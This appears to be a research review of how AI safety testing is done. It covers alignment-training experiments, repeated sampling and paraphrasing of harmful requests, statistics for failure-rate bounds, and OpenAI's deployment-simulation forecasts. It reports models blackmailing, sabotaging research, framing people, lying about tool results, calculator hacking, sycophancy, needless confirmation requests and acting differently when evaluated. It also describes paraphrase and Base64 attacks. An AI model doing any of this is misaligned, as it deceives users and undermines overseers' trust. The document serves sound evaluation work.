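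They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three dilemmas that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model avoids the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
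| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprising, because thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made little difference. The last is more encouraging, because the model had no tools in those conversations and only advised a user who faced a dilemma, yet the training changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself.

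The models in the last two rows had the same result on this test but behaved differently elsewhere. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misalignment. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. To check whether a fix worked, testers therefore need situations that differ from those used to make it.

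The advice conversations worked largely because a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training, so using different situations in training isn't enough by itself to make good behaviour carry over. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

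Most of these experiments trained models to imitate example answers, which is simpler than preference optimisation. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, though they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work in larger models. A rate of 1% would also be very high for a serious failure in wide use. The experiments show that trained behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but they are far too small to show that it carries over to all of them.

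Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, add evidence that fixes can carry over. They had AI agents design training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, existing benchmarks could already measure these failures, and the agents could keep trying until a method worked, which a developer can't do for a failure that nobody has noticed.

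Despite these successes, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, remains pessimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier results are consistent with this, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carried over widely only after trying other approaches that did not.

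Developers also can't yet predict these effects from the training data alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. The same safety data can therefore lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations, depending on what a model learned before.

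The effects of removing bad examples are also hard to predict. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied training in which one model, the teacher, writes the answers that another model learns to imitate. They traced two unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Evidently, the model could still pick up the traits from other training examples that did not obviously contain them. A tester who finds nothing wrong in the training data therefore can't conclude that the model will behave well.

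### Familiar requests, sampled many times

The experiments so far varied the situation, but Angell and colleagues kept each request the same and sampled more responses to it. In their full results, they compare one greedy response with 10,000 random samples for each of the 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
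|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from responses that aren't rare, since a model that answers a request harmfully 30% of the time may still refuse in its single greedy response. A smaller test by Angell and colleagues, which took 100 samples for each of a subset of 100 requests, helps separate the two cases. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of these requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 17% and Phi-4 to 5%. Most of the failures in the right-hand column therefore involved responses too rare to show up reliably in 100 tries.

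If the judge produced false positives equally often for every model, those errors could account for all of Olmo's 17.9% but only a small part of Llama's 74%.

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. When Angell and colleagues took few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it gave them to more requests after about 1,000 samples per request. A developer who compares two models using one response per prompt could pick the one that fails more often in heavy use.

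Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks and found the same rise with repeated sampling. The share of prompts with an unsafe response also grew when they raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A higher temperature can help a tester find failures, but the results no longer measure how often users would see a failure at the normal setting.

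Hajra and colleagues also tested whether training on a wider range of bad responses suppresses them better. Their method generates the openings of many responses, discards those that resemble one another or seem unlikely to become unsafe, and completes the rest. They then used the unsafe responses as negative examples in training. After this training, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% when the negative examples came from ordinary sampling. The comparison supports the view that training works better when its samples cover more of the bad responses.

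All the models in these sampling experiments are small, open and old by the standards of late 2026. Larger commercial models may refuse much more consistently, and their developers often add separate filters that block harmful responses, so the percentages for those systems could be far lower.

### Small changes of wording

Rewording can make a familiar request unfamiliar. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Most of the paraphrases kept the original meaning and none contained tricks designed to defeat safety training, but they changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

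When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of giving a harmful response, or about one in a million. When the request was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate rose to 0.19. A tester who sampled the original wording 10,000 times would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a harmful response. Sampling each of the 26 wordings of the request once would have given at least a 19% chance.

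Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate probabilities as small as one in a million. They could not check estimates that small by direct sampling, but they did confirm the larger pattern that way. For each of 100 requests, they took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk out of 25 and sampled 100 responses to it. The share of requests with a harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A typical paraphrase would have a smaller effect.

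Some paraphrases also subtly changed the meaning of the request. One original prompt asked which household cleaners the user could use to poison a neighbour's dog. The paraphrase asked which cleaning agents "might poison" the dog, which a worried neighbour could also ask. A model that answers the second question more readily may be responding sensibly to the difference in meaning, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift comes from wording alone. But users' questions vary in both wording and meaning, and a test has to cover both.

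Red-teaming works best when it both varies prompts and repeats them. Hajra and colleagues found that methods which search only for better prompts exposed fewer failures and used more resources than their method of sampling varied responses to a fixed prompt. Combining the two exposed a wider range of failures than either alone.

### Where a tester should look first

The evidence supports some regions of suspicion more strongly than others.

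| Region | Evidence that training may not reach it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Yu and colleagues and Plaut on open models; Kutasov and colleagues on Claude 4 | Simulated tasks, mostly on older models |
| Rare responses to familiar requests, and rewordings of them | Angell and colleagues; Hajra and colleagues | Small open models, one request at a time |
| New product features | Claude 4's failures with tools; the effect of changing the model's name | Few features tested |
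| Long conversations | Misbehaviour by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview in long sessions | No controlled comparison of short and long sessions |
| Unusual languages and formats | The Base64 example | Dates from 2023; says little about other languages |

Harmful behaviour is a particular concern in long conversations for two reasons. Each reply becomes part of the input to the next, so after 50 exchanges the model is almost certainly responding to a text that no one has tested. The chance of at least one failure also grows with each response. If each of 50 responses independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about one conversation in 200 would contain a harmful response. Real responses are not independent, because after one harmful response the model may produce more, or the user may correct it. However, the fixes that Chen and colleagues studied still worked in audits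 with several turns. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests, and they note that extending their method to conversations would require simulating users' replies. Any error in that simulation would affect the estimated risk.

The 2023 Base64 example shows how a gap can arise for unusual languages and formats, but developers have had three years to train against Base64, and it may no longer work on current models. A similar gap can arise in any language or format that a model can understand but that its safety data seldom include. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases offer indirect support, since even small changes within English had large effects. A translation changes far more of the words, but it doesn't necessarily make a harmful response more likely.

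New product features may affect a model's behaviour by changing its situation, even when users write the same prompts. Such features include tools and the name a company gives to an assistant built on someone else's model. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model had learned to associate good behaviour with the character called Claude and behaved well less consistently when playing other characters. The result comes from one fictional scenario and one older model, but companies routinely rename assistants, so the effect is worth checking for.

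A tester can estimate how a new feature affects the failure rate by running the same prompts with and without it, as Yu and colleagues did with the payment tool. But prompts written before the feature existed will not include the new things people ask for once they have it, so the tester also needs prompts that only make sense with the feature turned on.

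## Deciding what the test must show and how large it must be

Once testers know where a model's training may be weak, they can search there for failures to fix, or they can measure how often users will run into them. These aims call for different prompts, and software engineers compared the two approaches long before language models existed. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the search for failures debug testing. The alternative is operational testing, in which the tester runs the program on each kind of input as often as it occurs in real use and waits for failures.

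In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) applies the distinction to language models and compares it to learning to drive. An instructor makes the pupil repeat difficult manoeuvres to correct mistakes, while an examiner wants evidence of how the pupil will drive on ordinary roads.

### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

Zhao's main example comes from a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 a year, ten times as many.

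In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

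A red team's count of successful attacks has the same weakness, because it gives equal weight to an attack no user would try and a phrase thousands of people type every day.

Rare faults can still matter when many computers run the same program. A fault that one computer would trigger once in 5,000 years would cause about 200 failures a year across a million computers. Frankl and colleagues judge a fault only by how often it causes a failure, not by how bad the failure is. That is reasonable for a program that occasionally crashes, but not for a model that might explain how to make a weapon.

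Developers therefore have reason to do both kinds of testing. Frankl and colleagues find that neither always produces the more reliable program. Debug testing can do better when testers guess correctly where the faults are, but it can also waste effort on trivial ones. Testers can estimate a failure rate from its results only if they know how much more often the test draws each prompt than users do and correct for the difference, as importance sampling does.

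A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate should specify the claim the test must support before starting. Zhao gives the example of a customer service model that handles billing disputes. The developer will accept it only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures, such as falsely telling a customer that a dispute is resolved, is below 2.5% of conversations. If the test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the model doesn't pass, even though the estimate is below the limit. Twelve failures in about 670 conversations would give roughly those figures. At the same failure rate, the test would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

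### The zero-failure bound

When failures are rare, a test will often find none. With a failure rate of p and one response to each of n independent prompts, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. A high enough failure rate would make a clean result surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the dividing line is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

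The same equation gives the number of clean prompts needed to rule out a given rate. The last column below shows how many failures would occur at that rate in a day of ChatGPT use, at 2.5 billion messages.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean prompts for 95% confidence | Clean prompts for 99% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | 299 | 459 | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.5 million |
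| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 29,956 | 46,050 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 299,572 | 460,515 | 25,000 |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 46 million | 250 |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 461 million | 25 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many prompts. ChatGPT handles 300 million messages in about three hours, so the largest samples in the table are ordinary traffic for a popular product. Before release, however, the developer has to find or write the prompts, generate the responses and judge every one.

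These sample sizes assume that the tester sees no failures. If the tester sees one, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 prompts instead of 2,995. The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the bound is low enough will lead to a false claim more than 5% of the time.

The reported bound also depends on whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the chance of setting the upper limit too low and the chance of setting the lower limit too high. After a clean result, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, which is higher than a one-sided interval would give for the same data.

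A test that finds no harmful responses also leaves the lower limit on their probability at zero. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly asked the open model Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen responses. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, which placed the probability of a harmful response between 0 and 26%. They then used the same budget to search the model's possible responses and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they found. This proved that the probability was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the upper and lower limits were still 13 orders of magnitude apart.

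### How far a clean result should change a tester's mind

A 95% confidence bound does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe. That chance also depends on what the tester believed beforehand and on how often an acceptable model would produce the same result. Kaur therefore compares two possibilities: the model fails at some worrying rate p, or it fails at a lower, acceptable rate, which she usually sets at p/2. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by the likelihood ratio

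Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. When prompts are drawn at random, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the budget allows.

If the worrying failure rate is 1%, a model that fails at that rate has a 5% chance of passing a 299-prompt test with no failures, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. But a model that fails half as often would pass only 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for the higher rate against the lower is about 0.22. A tester who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher rate an 18% chance after a pass. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 prompts without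 a failure, and cutting them a hundredfold takes 915.

The 520 prompts of AdvBench are therefore quite informative about a 1% failure rate, but they provide little evidence about a 0.1% rate. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model with half that failure rate would have a 77% chance. If a tester initially considered the two rates equally likely, a pass would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

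Kaur sets the required ratio by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the tester starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the test has to cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 9,204 prompts with no failures for a worrying rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

She then assumes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent prompts and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. With these assumptions, the test fails to meet the standard for any worrying rate below

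ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that below this rate developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Her boundary depends heavily on the assumed budget of 100,000 prompts. With ten million, it falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Angell and colleagues drew over three million responses from each of their models, so 100,000 is not a technical limit on responses, although they used only 313 different requests. The boundary also depends on the standard. With 100,000 prompts, it rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁵ if the test must cut the odds a hundredfold instead of halving them. Cheaper sampling and judging will lower the boundary, but only in proportion to the increase in prompts.

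Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which for 520 prompts happens at worrying rates above about 0.13%. The claim is correct but easy to misread, because both results can favour the better model. At a worrying rate of 1%, the worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the better model, though weaker than no failures.

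Comparing two models takes a larger sample than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A developer who has tested a new model on a few hundred prompts may therefore be able to put an upper limit on its failure rate, but not to show that it improves on the previous version.

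### Telling unsafe models from safe ones

Testers can reduce the number of trials by attacking the model instead of drawing prompts at random. Kaur extends the calculation to any procedure, including a campaign in which an expert adjusts each prompt after reading the previous response. If q₁ is the chance that the campaign finds harm when the model is unsafe, and q₀ is the chance that it does so when the model is acceptable, then a campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

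Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth (0.1/0.9) of their earlier value. Matching this with random prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, for a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing reduces the odds by only a third, and even five such campaigns that find nothing provide less evidence than one did before. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, finding nothing provides no evidence.

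This is why Kaur argues that testers should judge a procedure by how sharply it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, not by its attack success rate. The success rate against unsafe models still matters because the ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) is never smaller than 1 − q₁. If a campaign catches only half of unsafe models, finding no failure can at best halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

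To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model testers already have good reason to consider acceptable. The positive control may also be a poor guide if the model under test behaves better when it recognises an evaluation.

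These estimates are very uncertain when they rest on only a few campaigns. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the control, the true value of q₁ could plausibly be as low as 56%. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign would roughly halve the odds if q₁ were 56%, but would divide them by nine if q₁ were 90%.

Each campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert tries 100 prompts and chooses each in light of the last response, the 100 results are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt.

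### More prompts or more responses to each prompt

With random sampling, a tester who can collect only a fixed number of responses must decide how to divide them among prompts. Let m be the number of prompts, k the number of responses to each, and T = mk the total. The estimated failure rate is the share of the T responses that fail.

Chance enters this estimate twice. The elicitation probability p(x) differs from prompt to prompt, and its variance across the population is V_between. For a given prompt, each response either fails or doesn't, which has variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). The average of this quantity over prompts is V_within. Taking k responses to a prompt divides the second kind of variance by k, and averaging over m prompts divides both kinds by m, so the variance of the estimate is

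(V_between + V_within/k)/m = (k V_between + V_within)/T.

With the total number of responses T fixed, increasing the number of responses per prompt, k, can only make the estimate less precise, so the best plan is to sample one response to each of T different prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for comparing language models, and *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses it to score candidate models during training.

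The rule assumes that new prompts are available at no extra cost. If a prompt costs c_p to obtain and each response costs c_r to generate and judge, the most precise estimate for a given sum of money comes from

k = √[(V_within/V_between) × (c_p/c_r)].

If an expert charges $10 to write a prompt, each response costs 10 cents, and the two variances are equal, the tester should take ten responses per prompt. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) finds that the best number of responses per prompt in training data depends on the same cost and variance ratios.

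Extra responses also help when the tester can't add prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

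Finding the worst prompt is a different problem. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts, with five responses per prompt in the first run and 150 per prompt in a separate second run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
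| Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Sampling thirty times as many responses barely changed the estimated failure rate, but it doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. The judge may have wrongly counted some of the additional prompts as failures, since it disagreed with a human on a fifth of the responses they both scored.

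Under the zero-failure bound, this kind of search can require millions of responses. To claim with 95% confidence that none of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 clean responses to each, or about three million in total. One clean response to each of three million different prompts would instead limit the average failure rate to one in a million. Neither test supports the other claim, because a few prompts could fail every time without raising the average above one in a million, and a prompt outside the set of 1,000 could be worse than any in it.

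Published advice on how many times to repeat a prompt is usually meant for more common failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment, because a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Ten responses may be enough to classify a prompt that often gets both safe and unsafe responses, but they have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

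Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also finds that deeper sampling can separate models with similar scores on a shallow test. But the shallow test used only a temperature of zero, while the deeper tests also used higher temperatures, which may explain some of the difference.

A tester can save money by sampling in two stages. Broadwater and Broadwater used the results of the first five responses to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Among the 10% that they ranked as riskiest for Qwen, 41% failed in the deeper run, compared with 16% of all the apparently safe prompts. Sampling only that riskiest tenth would have found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Ranking prompts by their similarity in meaning to those that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. Both rankings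 are based on observed failures, so they are likely to be least useful when the first stage finds none.

### Correlated responses

A test with several responses per prompt can look much larger than it is, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

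ρ = V_between/(V_between + V_within).

If ρ is 0, responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always fails or never does. Substituting ρ into the variance formula shows that T responses, taken k at a time, give an estimate as precise as

T/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent responses would. The denominator is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to correct for interviewing people in groups, such as households.

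Suppose a test uses 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 responses are equivalent to about 1,980 independent ones. Ten responses per prompt would be equivalent to about 1,818. The other 90,000 responses therefore add the equivalent of only 162, and further responses to the same prompts could not raise the total above 2,000.

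A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The counts in Broadwater and Broadwater's first run imply a correlation of about 0.6 for Qwen and 0.5 for Gemma, assuming that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1).

If all 100,000 responses are clean, a tester who ignored the correlation would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/100,000, or 0.003%. Replacing 100,000 with the effective sample size of 1,980 gives 0.15%, fifty times as high. But Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, not the probability of seeing no failures. She recommends the beta-binomial model, which calculates that probability from a beta distribution of elicitation probabilities.

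In that model, with ρ = 0.5 and rare failures, the second response to a prompt adds half as much to the chance of finding a failure as the first, the third adds a third as much, and the hundredth adds a hundredth. Together, 100 responses to a prompt are worth about 5.2 independent ones, so the whole test is worth about 5,200 and the upper bound is 0.058%. That is less than half the bound from the rough method, but about 19 times the bound you get by ignoring correlation.

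Taking one response per prompt doesn't guarantee independence either, because many prompts are similar. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the margin of error tripled, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. Safety benchmarks often contain families of prompts built from the same template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same family, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

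Counting prompts and responses together can make a result impossible to interpret. In an example Kaur takes from the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate for prompts is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate for responses can't be calculated, because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

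Testers can estimate the correlation between responses to the same prompt from a pilot study with several responses per prompt, but only if the pilot contains failures. A pilot with no failures can't show whether failures are spread thinly over all prompts or concentrated in a few. Testers don't need to know this correlation to estimate an average failure rate if they sample prompts independently and draw one response to each.

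## Sampling the conversations users actually have

Before release, a new model has no users, so a tester can't draw prompts from its traffic. The nearest substitute is the traffic of the model it will replace. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, had the next model answer the users' messages, and counted the failures. This method, which they call deployment simulation, allows operational testing before a product is released.

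### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. The tester picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. This opening part is the prefix.
2. The new model writes the next response, with settings and tools as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
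4. The tester adds any new kinds to the list, freezes the judge's instructions for each kind, and counts the failures. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the tester runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Sampling messages instead of whole conversations gives long conversations more weight. A conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prompt as one with a single message. This weighting is right for estimating a failure rate per response. Freezing the judge's instructions rules out a change in scoring as the cause of a gap between forecast and outcome.

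The simulation stops after one response. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But stopping there leaves out users' reactions to the response, and Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using such reactions to find unknown failures.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

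The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

It is easiest to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI already uses a test called Challenging Prompts to predict this. The test consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the forbidden-content categories. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

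The simulation's five extra correct predictions all concerned extremism or violent wrongdoing. On extremism, no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, which makes the test a poor guide there. It predicted no direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted that as a miss. In the ten cases where Challenging Prompts did predict a direction, it was right in seven and the simulation in nine, a much smaller gap. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 cases out of 14 and Challenging Prompts in 9.

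Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and release, with the median forecast off by a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so simply assuming that the old model's rates would continue would also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

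The registered test also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates. It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). These are some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
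|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average score depends heavily on a few common failures. The assumption of unchanged rates scores better than the simulation overall, but the simulation would score better if fabricated facts were excluded. Excluding lying about tools would instead widen the assumption's lead.

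Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times. That comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in each of those categories. A tester also can't know before release which categories will change that much. The simulation came closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less.

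The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also modest. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team found and corrected two errors in its data after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts the team registered before release gave p = 0.13.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

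In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. The forecast implied that the rate would fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

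To find the cause, they ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own. Then

actual rate / r(5.4→5.2) = [actual rate / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)].

The ratio of the actual rate to r(5.4→5.4) measures environment error. The model and the conversations are the same in both, so apart from chance, any difference must come from the software and tools around the model. The ratio of r(5.4→5.4) to r(5.4→5.2) measures prompt-distribution error, because only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

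Environment error caused most of the worst misses. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the simulated responses through different software from the real product. They have since fixed this.

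A developer can check for environment error before release by having the current model answer messages from its own old conversations, then comparing its failure rate on them with its known failure rate. This check would miss a fault that affects only the new model.

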